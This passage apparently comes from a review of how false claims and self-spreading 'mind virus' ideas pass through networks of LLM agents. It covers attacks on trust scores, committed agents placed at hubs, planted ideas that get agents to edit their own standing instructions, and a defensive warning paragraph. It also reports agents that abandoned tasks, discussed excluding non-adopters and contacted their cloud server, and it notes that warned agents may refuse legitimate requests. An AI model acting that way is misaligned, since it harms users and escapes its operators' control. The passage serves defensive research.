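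| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Against an attacker that lies from the start, the warm-up at least halved the attacker's success rate for every model. Sparse updates lowered it for four of the five models but raised it from 10% to 16% for MiniMax-M2.5, although Abedini and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across models.

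Against the adaptive attacker, the warm-up alone was much worse than no defence. The attack's success rate on GPT-OSS-120B, which had been the hardest model to mislead, rose from 9% to 95% once the attacker had a high trust score. The instruction to follow trusted agents seems to have overridden the model's own judgment. Continuing to update the scores after the warm-up undid most of the damage, but the attack still succeeded more often against three of the five models than it had with no defence.

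The defence also requires a central owner with a supply of questions with known answers that agents cannot tell apart from real work. A company running its own team of agents could provide this for routine tasks. An open network of agents from many providers has no such owner, and Abedini and colleagues leave a decentralized version to future work.

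## Simulated populations: which positions matter most

In live tests by Abedini and colleagues, a stubborn agent did the most damage from the hub of a small team. Those tests don't show how many such agents an attacker would need in a population of thousands, where running a live model at every node is very expensive. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured that number for one simple task, using simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents.

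### The naming game

In the naming game, a computer repeatedly picks two agents, and each says one of two words. If the words match, both agents gain points, and if they differ, both lose a smaller number of points. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings. Nothing rewards agreement across the whole population, but most populations settle on one word, which becomes their convention. Passaro and colleagues used eleven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she" or "tall" and "short".

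The simulations used tables of recorded probabilities in place of live language models. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had described every possible memory to each model and recorded how likely it was to say each word. With two words and up to five remembered meetings, there are 1,365 possible memories, so each model's table has 1,365 probabilities. The tables closely reproduced the behavior of populations of live models. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

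Passaro and colleagues placed these agents on four kinds of network. In a fully connected population, any agent can meet any other. In a random regular network, every agent has four channels. In the other two networks, the number of channels per agent, or degree, follows a power law. An exponent of 2.5 makes the network very uneven. With 10,000 agents, the mean degree is 8.6 and hubs have up to 100 channels. An exponent of 5 makes the network nearly even, with a mean degree of 4.8.

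### How many committed agents overturn a convention

A committed agent always says the same word and never learns from its meetings, so it resembles the persistent sources in the opinion models. Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents in agreement on one word and committed some of them to the other. They measured the critical fraction, which is the smallest share of committed agents at which the population switches in at least half of the runs. They did this for each model and word pair, in both directions, with the committed agents at the best-connected nodes, at random nodes or at the least-connected nodes. The table gives the median critical fractions.

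| Position of the committed agents | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Highest degree | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Lowest degree | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the very uneven network, an attacker would need about 260 hubs, 1,600 random agents or 3,490 of the least-connected agents. On the nearly even network, choosing hubs only halves the number needed. In every condition, the committed share needed was no larger with hubs than with random agents, and no larger with random agents than with the least-connected agents.

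Hubs have this advantage because they meet others more often. The computer picks a random channel and lets the agents at its two ends play, so an agent plays in proportion to its degree. The effect of committed agents should therefore depend on the share of all channel ends they hold, which we can estimate from the networks' degree distributions. On the very uneven network, the best-connected 2.6% of agents hold about 16% of the channel ends, as do a random 16% of agents, and the least-connected 35% hold about 17%. On the nearly even network, all three medians correspond to about 13% of the channel ends.

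These figures compare medians over many conditions, so the rule may not hold for every word pair. But the match suggests that a hub's position matters little beyond the number of meetings it gives the hub. Similarly, in the grok-4.3 experiment of Niu and colleagues, extra channels produced more converts only by exposing more agents.

An agent's value to an attacker would then be proportional to its degree, rather than to the square of its degree as in the epidemic model with constant exposure per channel. In the earlier network of 1,000 agents, a hub would be worth about seven random agents in the naming game, compared with 17 in the epidemic model.

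The advantage would shrink further if agents took turns starting conversations. Passaro and colleagues describe a rule in which the computer picks a random agent and then one of its neighbours. Their equations imply that, under this rule, a hub with 55 channels on the very uneven network would take part in about 3.7 times as many meetings as the average agent, down from 6.3 times. They used the rule to study how fast populations agree, but not to measure critical fractions.

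### Where the model matters more than the position

The medians don't show the large differences between models and words. Llama is the main exception. For each pair, Passaro and colleagues call the word that a fully connected population prefers the strong convention and the other the weak one. In six of the nine Llama pairs with a stable weak convention, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn it, too few for the method to reliably measure a difference between positions. In the two Llama pairs where the weak convention was not stable, it collapsed without any committed agents.

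At the other extreme, three QwQ pairs switched in one direction only when at least 97.7% of the agents were committed, even with the hubs chosen first. For the pair "young" and "old", committing fewer than 0.1% of agents, placed at the hubs, was enough to cause a switch in the opposite direction. An operator could not have predicted either result from the network alone.

The shape of the network also affected models differently. With randomly placed committed agents, Phi-4's strong convention had a median critical fraction of 29% in a fully connected population and 13% on the random regular network. For Llama's strong convention, the figures were 24% and 31%. Testing a fully connected population may therefore overstate or understate how stable a deployed one is. The network occasionally changed which convention won. With 10,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" won every run when any agent could meet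 any other, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four channels.

### What this means for defence

Passaro and colleagues placed attackers in the network but did not immunize any agents, so their result supports preventing attackers from taking over hubs. It also gives a rough idea of how much this would help. Suppose an operator keeps attackers out of the 250 best-connected agents on the very uneven network. By the estimate above, the next 600 or so agents hold the same share of channel ends, so the attacker would need about 600 agents instead of 260. That is still far fewer than the 1,600 needed at random positions.

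Hardening a hub so that it never gives up the existing convention might help more, because the hub would then act as a committed agent for the defenders. The study did not test two opposing committed groups, so it doesn't show how many hardened hubs would be needed to offset a given number of attackers.

The naming game also concerns conventions, where a word is right only because others use it. Its agents have no evidence to look up and score points only by matching their partners. The budgeting agent in the heat-pump team could check the 400,000 figure against national statistics, and a model that does so should be harder to convert than the agents in the game. The critical fractions are probably more informative about matters that a group settles by agreement, such as a file format or a project name. They are likely to be too low for checkable claims, unless the agents don't check them.

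### Live agents and a computed reproduction number

In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) tested live models on checkable facts. Six agents, two each running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 questions from two factual question sets over five rounds. From the second round on, each agent read its neighbours' previous answers. In the attacks, one or two compromised agents introduced false claims, or the component that checks claims was biased towards accepting them. The table compares three layouts under attack.

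| Layout | Defence | False claims | Reproduction number | Cascade size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | None | 9.1% | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| Ring | Adaptive | 5.2% | 0.61 | 1.2 |
| Fully connected | None | 12.6% | 1.13 | 4.8 |
| Fully connected | Adaptive | 7.3% | 0.81 | 2.5 |
| Scale-free | None | 13.9% | 1.21 | 5.6 |
| Scale-free | Adaptive | 8.6% | 0.92 | 3.2 |

The scale-free network, which has hubs, did worst on every measure, but one of those measures, Jamshidi's reproduction number, misses some of the effect of hubs. Jamshidi calculates it from a formula for the probability that each agent adopts a claim from each other agent, rather than by counting new carriers. These probabilities are added up for each agent, and the totals are averaged over the team. Like the mean degree, this average doesn't fully reflect the effect of hubs. In a star of six agents with an adoption probability of 0.5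 per channel, the average is 0.83, but the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these probabilities is 1.12. The defended scale-free team may therefore be less safely below the threshold than its value of 0.92 suggests.

Some of the danger attributed to hubs may also come from the formula itself. A fully connected team of six has every possible channel, so a team with hubs can only get a higher total if its adoption probabilities per channel are higher. In the formula, that probability rises with the sender's confidence and with a term for the influence that the network's structure gives the sender, and it falls when the two agents disagree. It is hard to tell how much of the scale-free network's higher score comes from the structural term.

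Jamshidi does not define cascade size. It cannot be the number of agents that carry a claim, because it reaches 7.6 under the strongest attacks on a team of six. The share of false claims is the most useful measure, and it was 4.8 points higher in the scale-free team than in the ring but only 1.3 points higher than in the fully connected team. A team of six is too small to show much about hubs, because no agent can have more than five neighbours.

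### What the adaptive defence changed

Jamshidi's defence reduces each agent's influence on the final answer as its share of false claims rises, uses an external checker to test individual claims, and switches off any agent with more than 20% false claims. Together, these measures lowered the overall share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2% and brought the reproduction number below 1 in all three layouts. Checking claims was the most effective single measure, lowering the share to 8.9%, compared with 9.7% for reducing agents' influence and 10.4% for switching agents off.

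With a limit of 10% instead of 20%, the defence switched agents off more readily. False claims fell further, to 6.1%, but the defence disabled an average of 1.9 of the six agents, and accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 84.1%. The defence also became less effective as the team grew. The defended reproduction number rose from 0.68 with three agents to 0.96 with twelve, and would probably exceed 1 in a somewhat larger team.

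The defence selects agents by their error rate and ignores their position. Jamshidi defines a structural risk score for finding agents that spread claims widely, but does not test whether checking those agents first works better than checking others. The study therefore supports the view that network layout matters, but does not show that hubs should get the protection.

The choice of model had a larger effect than the network layout. Without any defence, 14.8% of the claims made by a team of six GPT-5.3 agents were false, compared with 8.8% for a team of six DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents. This gap is wider than the one between the ring and the scale-free network. The defence cut the GPT-5.3 team's share to 9.1%, still slightly above the undefended DeepSeek team's.

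### Disinformation about a brand

A company may also want to know whom to warn before a false claim about its products spreads, and who should correct the claim afterwards. Boots (2026) simulated this problem with 1,000 agents in *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation*. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. An agent's chance of believing a claim depends on its susceptibility, its attitude to the brand, its trust in the source and how often it has heard the claim.

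Boots describes four ways the company can choose agents for a warning or correction. It can pick the most connected agents, those that bridge communities, or trusted validators within each community, or it can broadcast to everyone. Boots reports no results comparing these options. The 540 runs vary the network, the intervention and how much a platform amplifies popular claims, with five runs for each combination, so they show how well the interventions worked overall but not which agents to choose.

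| Intervention | Highest share of believers at one time | Share that ever passed the claim on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 78% |
| Advance warning | 79% | 74% |
| Correction by trusted third parties | 49% | 37% |
| Broadcast rebuttal by the company | 47% | 57% |
| Company correction after the claim has spread | 35% | 48% |
| Warning, trusted third parties and early correction | 24% | 18% |

Advance warning is the closest of these measures to hardening, but by itself it cut the peak share of believers in the scale-free network only from 97% to 93%. The effect was probably so small because warned agents were less susceptible but not immune, and hearing the claim repeatedly made them more likely to believe it. This fits the earlier calculation, in which partly hardened hubs lose much of their protection once many neighbours carry a claim.

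Correction by trusted third parties comes closest to testing targeting, because they correct only their own neighbourhoods or communities. Its peak was lower than the broadcast rebuttal's in the small-world network (33% against 47%), much higher in the random network (68% against 42%) and the same in the scale-free network (61%). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because Boots's rules also make third parties more believable than the company.

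The strategies rank differently on persistence. After the company's late correction, 38% of corrected agents went back to believing the claim, compared with 7% after correction by trusted third parties. The combined strategy contained the claim in 89 of its 90 runs, while the company's late correction did so in only one. These differences follow largely from the relapse and credibility rules that Boots chose, so the rules would need measured values before anyone applied them to a team of language models.

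### Do hubs come first?

All three studies found that hubs can make a population more vulnerable, but they measured different things. In Boots's simulation without any intervention, the claim peaked at 97% of agents in the scale-free network and 81% in the random one. In Jamshidi's experiment, the team with hubs produced only slightly more false claims than the fully connected one. Passaro and colleagues found that an attacker who chooses hubs needs one-sixth as many agents, but an attacker with randomly placed agents often gained nothing from the network having hubs. For example, GPT-4o's strong convention had a median critical fraction of 15% on the very uneven network and 12% on the random regular one, where every agent has four channels.

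The difference probably comes from how agents change their minds. Hubs speed up a simple contagion. In the naming game, however, a hub that uses the established word keeps meeting agents that also use it, so a few committed neighbours rarely convert it. Hubs can therefore stabilize a convention until attackers take them over. The networks also differ in their average number of channels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hubs.

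None of the three studies compares defending hubs with defending random agents, but an older experiment with live models does. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of six agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of them malicious, on commonsense questions. The defence checked the outputs of the most central 30% of agents, ranked by a combination of degree, betweenness and closeness (how few steps separate an agent from the others). When it found an error, it traced the error back through the agents whose messages had led to it. The table shows the teams' accuracy.

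| Layout | No checks | Random agents checked | Most central agents checked | All agents checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 68.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Tree | 65.3% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Chain | 67.9% | 87.7% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Ring | 65.4% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Fully connected | 68.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% |

As the theory of targeted immunization predicts, checking central agents helped most in the star and made almost no difference in the ring and the fully connected team, where all positions are equivalent. The gain was small, at most about five points, because checking random agents already recovered most of the lost accuracy. In such a small team, checkers can probably trace errors back to the malicious agent from almost any starting point. Checking a hub's messages is also different from making the hub harder to fool.

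An earlier simulation blocked well-connected agents, but did not compare this with blocking random ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures*, had about 300 GPT-3.5 agents with invented personalities decide whether to share fake political news. Once the news had reached 10% of the agents, the researchers blocked well-connected agents whose personalities made them likely to share it. This reduced sharing in all three networks. Telling agents that the news was false reduced sharing in two of the networks, but not significantly in the third, which was scale-free.

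An operator can also place its most capable models at the hubs. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025) reports that true information spreads furthest when capable models hold influential positions. In a coordination test in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), placing the strongest agents at the best-connected positions instead of the periphery improved the result by 1.5 points with 8 agents and 10.6 points with 50. In networks with weak hubs, it improved the result by only 2.2 points with 16 agents and lowered it by 2.9 points with 32, though the loss may be noise. However, *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports that in networks that agents form themselves, hallucinations from central agents spread faster and further than those from peripheral ones. A stronger model at a hub therefore helps only if it makes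 few enough errors to offset their wider spread.

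## Experiments on ideas passed from agent to agent and changed on the way

The simulations of network position count how many agents end up with a given word or answer, which can't change much on the way. A claim in ordinary language can change more, because agents may shorten it, soften it or fit it to their own work as they pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how often live agents passed an idea on and how much of it remained.

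The researchers, who work at Anthropic or in its fellows program, use "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads agents who adopt it to pass it on. Some of the ideas they planted were beliefs, such as devotion to whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, or the supremacy of one country or of AI over people. Others called for an action, ranging from writing an advertisement into a file to deleting a user's documents. A false sales figure is different because it spreads in reports that agents would send anyway. But few other experiments have followed anything through so many live agents in a row.

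### A team of six coding agents

In the first setting, one of six agents had the idea in its instructions from the start and could only send messages. The other five took programming tasks from a shared queue, messaged each other, worked on shared files and kept private notes. Just before losing its context, each had one last turn to write down what mattered to it. A judge model then scored the notes from 0 to 3, and only agents that scored 3, for clearly advocating the idea, counted as carriers.

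Harmless ideas spread among agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and among those running Google's Gemini 3 Flash, while harmful ones generally spread only among the Gemini agents. Agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B also adopted the idea of AI supremacy, but those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Gemini agents that adopted the idea stopped their work, wrote it into shared files and discussed shutting out agents that had not adopted it. Seriously harmful actions were rare, though in one of 20 trials an agent sent a request to the cloud server it was running on.

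The researchers also tried a layout in which the planted agent could reach only one colleague, which could reach the rest. Adoption was low because the idea usually failed to spread from that colleague to the others. Most of the spread in the fully connected team therefore came directly from the planted agent. That agent resembled the persistent source in the opinion models, and its success does not show that the agents it converted could convert others.

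### A chain of brief meetings

The second setting tests this. Two agents exchange messages over ten turns each and then lose their context, so only their files persist. One of each agent's files holds its standing instructions, which the model reads every time the agent wakes up and which the agent can edit. The researchers copied this arrangement from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

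The researchers planted an idea in the first agent and had it meet each agent in a fresh batch separately. A judge model decided which of these agents had stored the idea in a form likely to make them pass it on, and those carriers then met the next batch. Following every carrier would have required simulating an exponentially growing number of agents, so the researchers fixed the number of meetings per step and divided them among the current carriers. The share of meetings that produced a new carrier estimates the probability of conversion at that step.

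For the ideas that called for an action, this probability depended heavily on where the carrier had stored the idea.

| Where the carrier had the idea | Share of later meetings | Partner converted | Failed because of the carrier | Failed because of the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in the first agent's standing instructions | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Stored in its own standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
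| Stored in other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Carriers that had stored the idea in other files mostly failed to pass it on because they never brought it up. The text was no longer in their context when they woke, and they missed it or dismissed it. When they did raise it, 55% of their partners adopted it (17 of 31), compared with 71% (55 of 77) for carriers with the idea in their standing instructions. In the terms of Niu and colleagues' model, where the idea was stored affected exposure much more than adoption.

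### The threshold these rates imply

If each meeting converts the partner with probability p, an agent carrying the idea that meets n agents new to it converts n × p of them on average. The idea therefore tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/p others, which is the rule Papadopoulos and colleagues give. That means two contacts are enough when p is 55%, and six are needed when p is 17%.

With ten contacts and a 55% chance of transmission at each, R is 5.5, and by the herd immunity formula 1 − 1/R, 82% of the agents must be fully immune to stop the spread. If carriers could store the idea only in ordinary files, ten contacts would give an R of 1.7 and a threshold of 41%, and with five contacts the idea would die out. Stopping agents from editing their own standing instructions may therefore reduce the spread as much as hardening a large share of the agents. The benefit could be smaller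 if agents without an editable instruction file consult their other files more often.

The 55% applies to ideas that the researchers had selected because they spread well. A model rewrote candidate versions over up to 14 generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best and accepted only those that survived a chain of five steps. Ordinary false claims aren't selected this way, so the figure does not measure how readily agents believe a colleague. It isn't an upper limit either. In some of the live teams of Xie and colleagues, planted errors that had not been selected this way converted readers at a higher rate, probably because the readers' job was to build on what they received.

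### What made agents easier or harder to convert

The model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune to the action ideas. Even the first agent, which had the idea in its standing instructions, refused it, deleted the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though its resistance weakened when its standing instructions were otherwise blank.

More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, even though the researchers had mostly selected these ideas for their success against Haiku, which should have favored GPT-5.4. In the coding team, GPT-5.4 had resisted the idea of AI supremacy, so an operator can't assume that a model that rejects one idea will reject another.

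Agents with a blank identity were easier to convert than agents with OpenClaw's default instructions. A detailed personality gave no protection against the action ideas, and one agent told to talk like a pirate adopted an idea in pirate dialect. When the researchers described the contact as part of a social network, agents became more suspicious and conversions fell substantially.

Having a task also lowered the rate, mostly through distraction. Carriers found their project files when they woke and did not pass the idea on. This distraction would help protect the heat-pump team from an idea unrelated to its work, but not from a false sales figure, because the figure is part of its task.

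### A warning that stopped the spread

The most effective protection was a short paragraph at the end of the agents' standing instructions. In it, the researchers explained that self-spreading ideas exist and that a request to do something and pass the request on is a sign of one. They wrote the paragraph in a single attempt, and none of the four action ideas spread among agents that had it.

They then tried to select ideas that could get past the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, none had spread beyond one step. Occasionally a warned agent carried out the action but refused to pass the idea on, which did the harm without adding to R.

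The warning is hard to evade because it describes the request to pass an idea on, which these ideas need in order to spread. In this setting, an idea without a clear request died out anyway, and an idea with one was easy to recognise. Papadopoulos and colleagues caution that an idea built on a jailbreak, a message that makes a model ignore its instructions, might still succeed.

For the same reason, the warning would do little against ordinary misinformation. The figure of 400,000 heat pumps contains no request, and agents forward it because forwarding findings is their job. This may also explain why the warning worked much better than Kanaan and colleagues' forewarning against false notices.

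A warning may lead agents to refuse legitimate requests to do something and pass it on, as when a coordinator asks a specialist to adopt a new deadline and tell its own assistants. Papadopoulos and colleagues also did not measure how often warned agents refuse such requests, though the forewarning used by Kanaan and colleagues did lead models to reject genuine notices.

### Hardened agents that cured carriers

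In many meetings between a carrier and a warned agent, the warned agent explained what it had noticed, and the carrier then removed the idea from its standing instructions. This matches the rumour models in which immune agents reply to a claim instead of ignoring it. Replying lowers the share of agents that need hardening.

Suppose a carrier meets ten agents one after another, a share v of all agents has the warning, and a warned agent cures the carrier with probability c. Each meeting converts the partner with probability 0.55 × (1 − v), and the carrier remains a carrier after each meeting with probability 1 − vc. Adding up the ten meetings gives

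R = 0.55 (1 − v) × [1 − (1 − vc)¹⁰] / (vc)

If warned agents cure nobody, R falls below 1 when 82% of the agents have the warning, as before. If they cure half the carriers they meet, 51% is enough. The researchers do not report a cure rate, so one half is only an illustrative value. The formula also does not account for carriers that relapse.

### The search for spread on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of members at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched its posts up to 18 March 2026 for ideas that had spread in this way. They removed a large advertising campaign for one crypto token, which cut the collection from 1.4 million posts to 0.7 million. They searched for keywords typical of requests to pass something on, which left about 35,000 posts. A model classified about 2,000 of these, by about 400 authors, as real attempts to get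 something passed on. The researchers then looked for other posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

In nearly every group of related posts, one account or a few had written most of the posts. In the most prominent case, a campaign asked agents to post in a particular forum and to repeat the invitation. Seven accounts posting at the same regular rate produced most of the traffic. Some other agents complied, but posting ended soon after the seven accounts stopped, and there was no sign that the agents that complied had recruited anyone else. An invented religion for agents did slightly better, as independent posts about it continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down, though people may have prompted some of them.

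In epidemic terms, each source on Moltbook produced a few carriers, and R stayed below 1. But the search would have missed most false claims because its keywords targeted explicit requests to spread a message. Wu, Ying and colleagues later described, in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), reports of OpenAI agents sharing strategies on unauthorized message boards, but they state that their own tests do not demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade.

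To test the social-network setting directly, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook and let six agents fill it with posts. A new agent then found a planted post at the top of its feed. If it stored the idea, the researchers erased its context, moved the clock forward two hours and observed what it posted. None of the ideas they selected for this test infected a second reader, even when the idea was harmless and the agents had blank identities. Readers were suspicious, other posts competed for their attention, and those that adopted the idea reposted it heavily diluted. The only partial success came when the researchers added ordinary malware that rewrote the reader's instructions directly. With the malware, one step of transmission succeeded about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4.

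The researchers conclude that mind viruses pose "a real but currently limited risk". These ideas take a lot of resources to make and often fail on other models, and someone who can reach every agent directly doesn't need an idea that spreads by itself. The researchers expect the risk to grow if companies run many specialized agents, some of which an outsider could reach only through several others. They warn that an established idea would be hard to remove, because any agents that still held it could convert the cleaned agents again. They describe their tests as artificial, since agents woke with little to do and talked for ten turns or more, which probably helped the ideas spread.

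### Ideas that faded while they spread

For the belief ideas, Papadopoulos and colleagues followed chains of up to ten steps. They counted an agent as a carrier if its files contained something likely to spread further, even if it no longer matched the original belief. They also asked the carriers questions designed to bring out the belief and scored the answers from 0 to 2. In some chains, this score fell step by step while the share of partners converted held steady, which means the agents were still passing on an idea but it had changed from the original.

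The ideas changed for two reasons. Carriers merged them with the default instructions they already had, and agents that retold them in their own words tended to make them more acceptable. A message about the rights of AI systems kept its ritual of acknowledging other agents but lost the part about rights. A message about dependence on American technology became a remark about the processor type and operating system the agents ran on.

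Other ideas kept their content over the whole chain because they included a request to copy the text word for word. Selection favoured such requests, and all four action ideas contained one. Their conversion rate dipped at the second step and then stayed roughly constant.

Some changes occurred even with exact copying. In chains of 20 steps, changes to two of the four action ideas soon died out, and most surviving copies were identical to the original. Changes to the other two ideas accumulated. Versions of one of these ideas split into two groups, one that had lost all resemblance to the original and one that drifted away from it slowly.

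The researchers then tested the surviving versions in 50 new meetings each, and some versions of these two ideas converted more partners than the originals had. A chain lets only successful versions continue, so it selects for spread even when nobody intends it to. The size of the improvement is uncertain because, at a conversion rate near 50%, chance moves a result from 50 meetings by about 7 percentage points, and the best-scoring of several versions will tend to look better than it is.

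### What retelling does to facts

Ideas probably drift in a particular direction as agents pass them on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) draws on models of iterated learning, in which each learner sees only what the previous one produced. These models predict that ideas drift towards what the learners already expect and away from the evidence.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested chains of 100 agents running Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent read a text and passed on "the important parts". On average, 8.8 of the 26 details in a news article survived, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. The town's name always survived, and sums of money and quantities usually did. Quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared within one to three steps.

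They also started chains from ten texts on artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten had converged on moderate confidence, at about 4.4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

This pattern makes false claims harder to catch. If the search agent had written that a single web page of unknown quality gives sales as 400,000, the next agents would probably pass on the number without the doubt about its source, and later agents would have less reason to check it.

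Agents distort a text much more when they rewrite it from a point of view. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) passed ten news articles along chains of 30 agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each agent had one of 21 personas, such as a medical expert, a young parent or a political partisan. After every rewrite, an auditor model checked how many of ten factual questions could still be answered correctly from the text. The researchers averaged the number of lost answers over each chain and called an average of up to 1 "factual error", above 1 and up to 3 "lie", and above 3 "propaganda".

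| Chains | Factual error | Lie | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same persona in all 30 positions | 47 of 210 | 97 of 210 | 66 of 210 |
| Mixed personas | 13 of 210 | 18 of 210 | 179 of 210 |

When every agent in a chain had the same persona, neutral news agencies, investigative journalists, and technical and medical experts lost few facts, while religious leaders, lifestyle influencers and partisans lost many. In the ten worst of these chains, losses typically jumped between the fifth and ninth rewrite and stayed high. Chains that mixed personas did much worse, with 85% falling in the worst category. With 30 positions and 21 personas, nearly every mixed chain must have included several of the personas that distort most, and a later expert who sees only the latest version can seldom restore what an earlier agent dropped.

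The labels overstate what the study measured. A text that leaves out four of the ten facts scores the same as one that gets four wrong, so some of the texts labeled "propaganda" may only have left facts out. The personas also had instructions to slant the news. The left-wing persona, for example, had to emphasize inequality and corporate exploitation. The experiment therefore shows how quickly facts disappear when agents rewrite news for different purposes, but not that agents turn news into propaganda without such instructions.

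Agents that try to relay a message faithfully can do so. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had agents pass on a work briefing of twelve facts six times, in five formats. At least 97% of the facts survived in every format with a strong model, but only 61% to 82% did with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. A simple instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes unchanged preserved everything with the strong model and worked best of the five with the small one.

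But faithful relaying also preserves errors. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along chains of agents running the small model. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the briefing contradicted it, so the agents had no way to notice the error. A team that relays its messages exactly will lose fewer warnings and sources, but it will also pass on false figures unchanged.

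### One claim, many versions, several values of R

The epidemic formulas assign a single R to each claim. If the claim changes as it spreads, each version has its own R, and the original can die out while a changed version takes over. Let f be the share of a carrier's converts that receive the original unchanged. The original grows only if R × f is above 1, so f must be above 1/R. That threshold is about 18% at an R of 5.5 and about 67% at an R of 1.5.

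Suppose each carrier of the original claim produces an average of 1.5 new carriers, 0.9 of the original and 0.6 of a changed version. Each carrier of the changed version produces an average of 1.3 new carriers, all of the changed version. If the outbreak starts with one carrier of the original, the tenth generation has an average of 0.35 carriers of the original and about 20 of the changed version. An operator who watches only for the original would report that the outbreak was over.

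In general, we can build a table like Niu and colleagues' K, with one row and one column per version. Each entry is the number of new carriers of one version that a carrier of the same or another version produces. The overall R is the table's largest eigenvalue. If older versions can change into newer ones but not back, this is the largest R that any version has for producing copies of itself, here 1.3. The version that matters most for the threshold may therefore not exist yet when someone measures R for the original.

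Drift also weakens immunity that is specific to one version. If an idea has an R of 5.5, immunity in 82% of agents is just enough to stop it. But if that immunity blocks only half of those agents' adoptions of a changed version that spreads equally well, the changed version has an R of 5.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.82), or about 3.2, and it spreads. Even if every agent were immune to the original, that immunity would have to block at least 82% of adoptions of the changed version to stop it.

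Hardening agents against a whole class of claims holds up better than correcting a single statement. The paragraph about self-spreading ideas works against any version that still asks agents to pass it on, and a requirement to check sources works against any version that can be checked. Training can give general or specific protection, depending on what the examples have in common.

An operator can easily find exact copies of a false claim by searching the logs for its text. Changed versions are harder to trace, and some no longer state the claim. Telling the heat-pump team that 400,000 is wrong corrects the forecasting agent, which quoted the number. But it may not undo the staffing agent's request for ten times too many installers, or reach anyone who has since planned around that request.

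## Experiments on correction, relapse and training for resistance

The "recovered" state of the SIR model poorly fits a language-model agent that relapses. Even if the agent does not relapse, the messages, notes and shared files it wrote while spreading a false claim can keep reaching readers after it has changed its mind.

### After the source falls silent

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* tests whether agents show the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. Most trials used six copies of one model, five of them honest and one, the fabricator, with instructions to defend a false claim whatever the others said. In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a small simulated web, read its neighbours' latest messages and its own notes, and then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain. An honest agent that accepted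 the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find by searching. The 540 claims all described things that do not exist, such as a Xiaomi wristband called the Rowan.

When asked about the claims directly, the ten models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds in the network, the honest agents' acceptance rate ranged from 33.7% for Claude Opus 5 in one layout to 96.0% for Qwen3-32B in another. For most models, the channel layout made little difference to the final rate. The fabricator's skill seems to have mattered more. Fully connected Opus 5 agents accepted 47.2% of the claims when the fabricator was also Opus 5, but only 10.0% of a sample of 100 claims when it was the small Qwen3-8B.

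Most of the spread came through search. Qwen3-8B agents that could search but not talk or keep notes accepted 85.0% of the claims, about as many as agents that could do all three. Agents that could only talk accepted 27.5%, and agents that had only their notes accepted 6.6%. An article reaches every agent that searches for the topic, so a map of only who messages whom would leave out the main route.

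To test whether acceptance would persist, the researchers silenced the fabricator from round 5 but left its articles and the honest agents' notes in place. By round 10, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility, for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving the fabricator active added at most 2.6 points. Banerjee and Moghaddas had also found that acceptance persisted in groups of 30 agents after they removed every agent that never gives up the claim.

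The two results may have different causes, however. In the groups of 30, the agents sustained the belief among themselves. In the Mandela experiment, the fabricator had stopped, but its old articles remained a source of the claim. They may account for most of the acceptance, which was 83.1% even when honest agents never published anything. The researchers did not try deleting the articles, which would have shown whether the honest agents could sustain the claim without them.

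### Notices sent to agents and corrections they have to find

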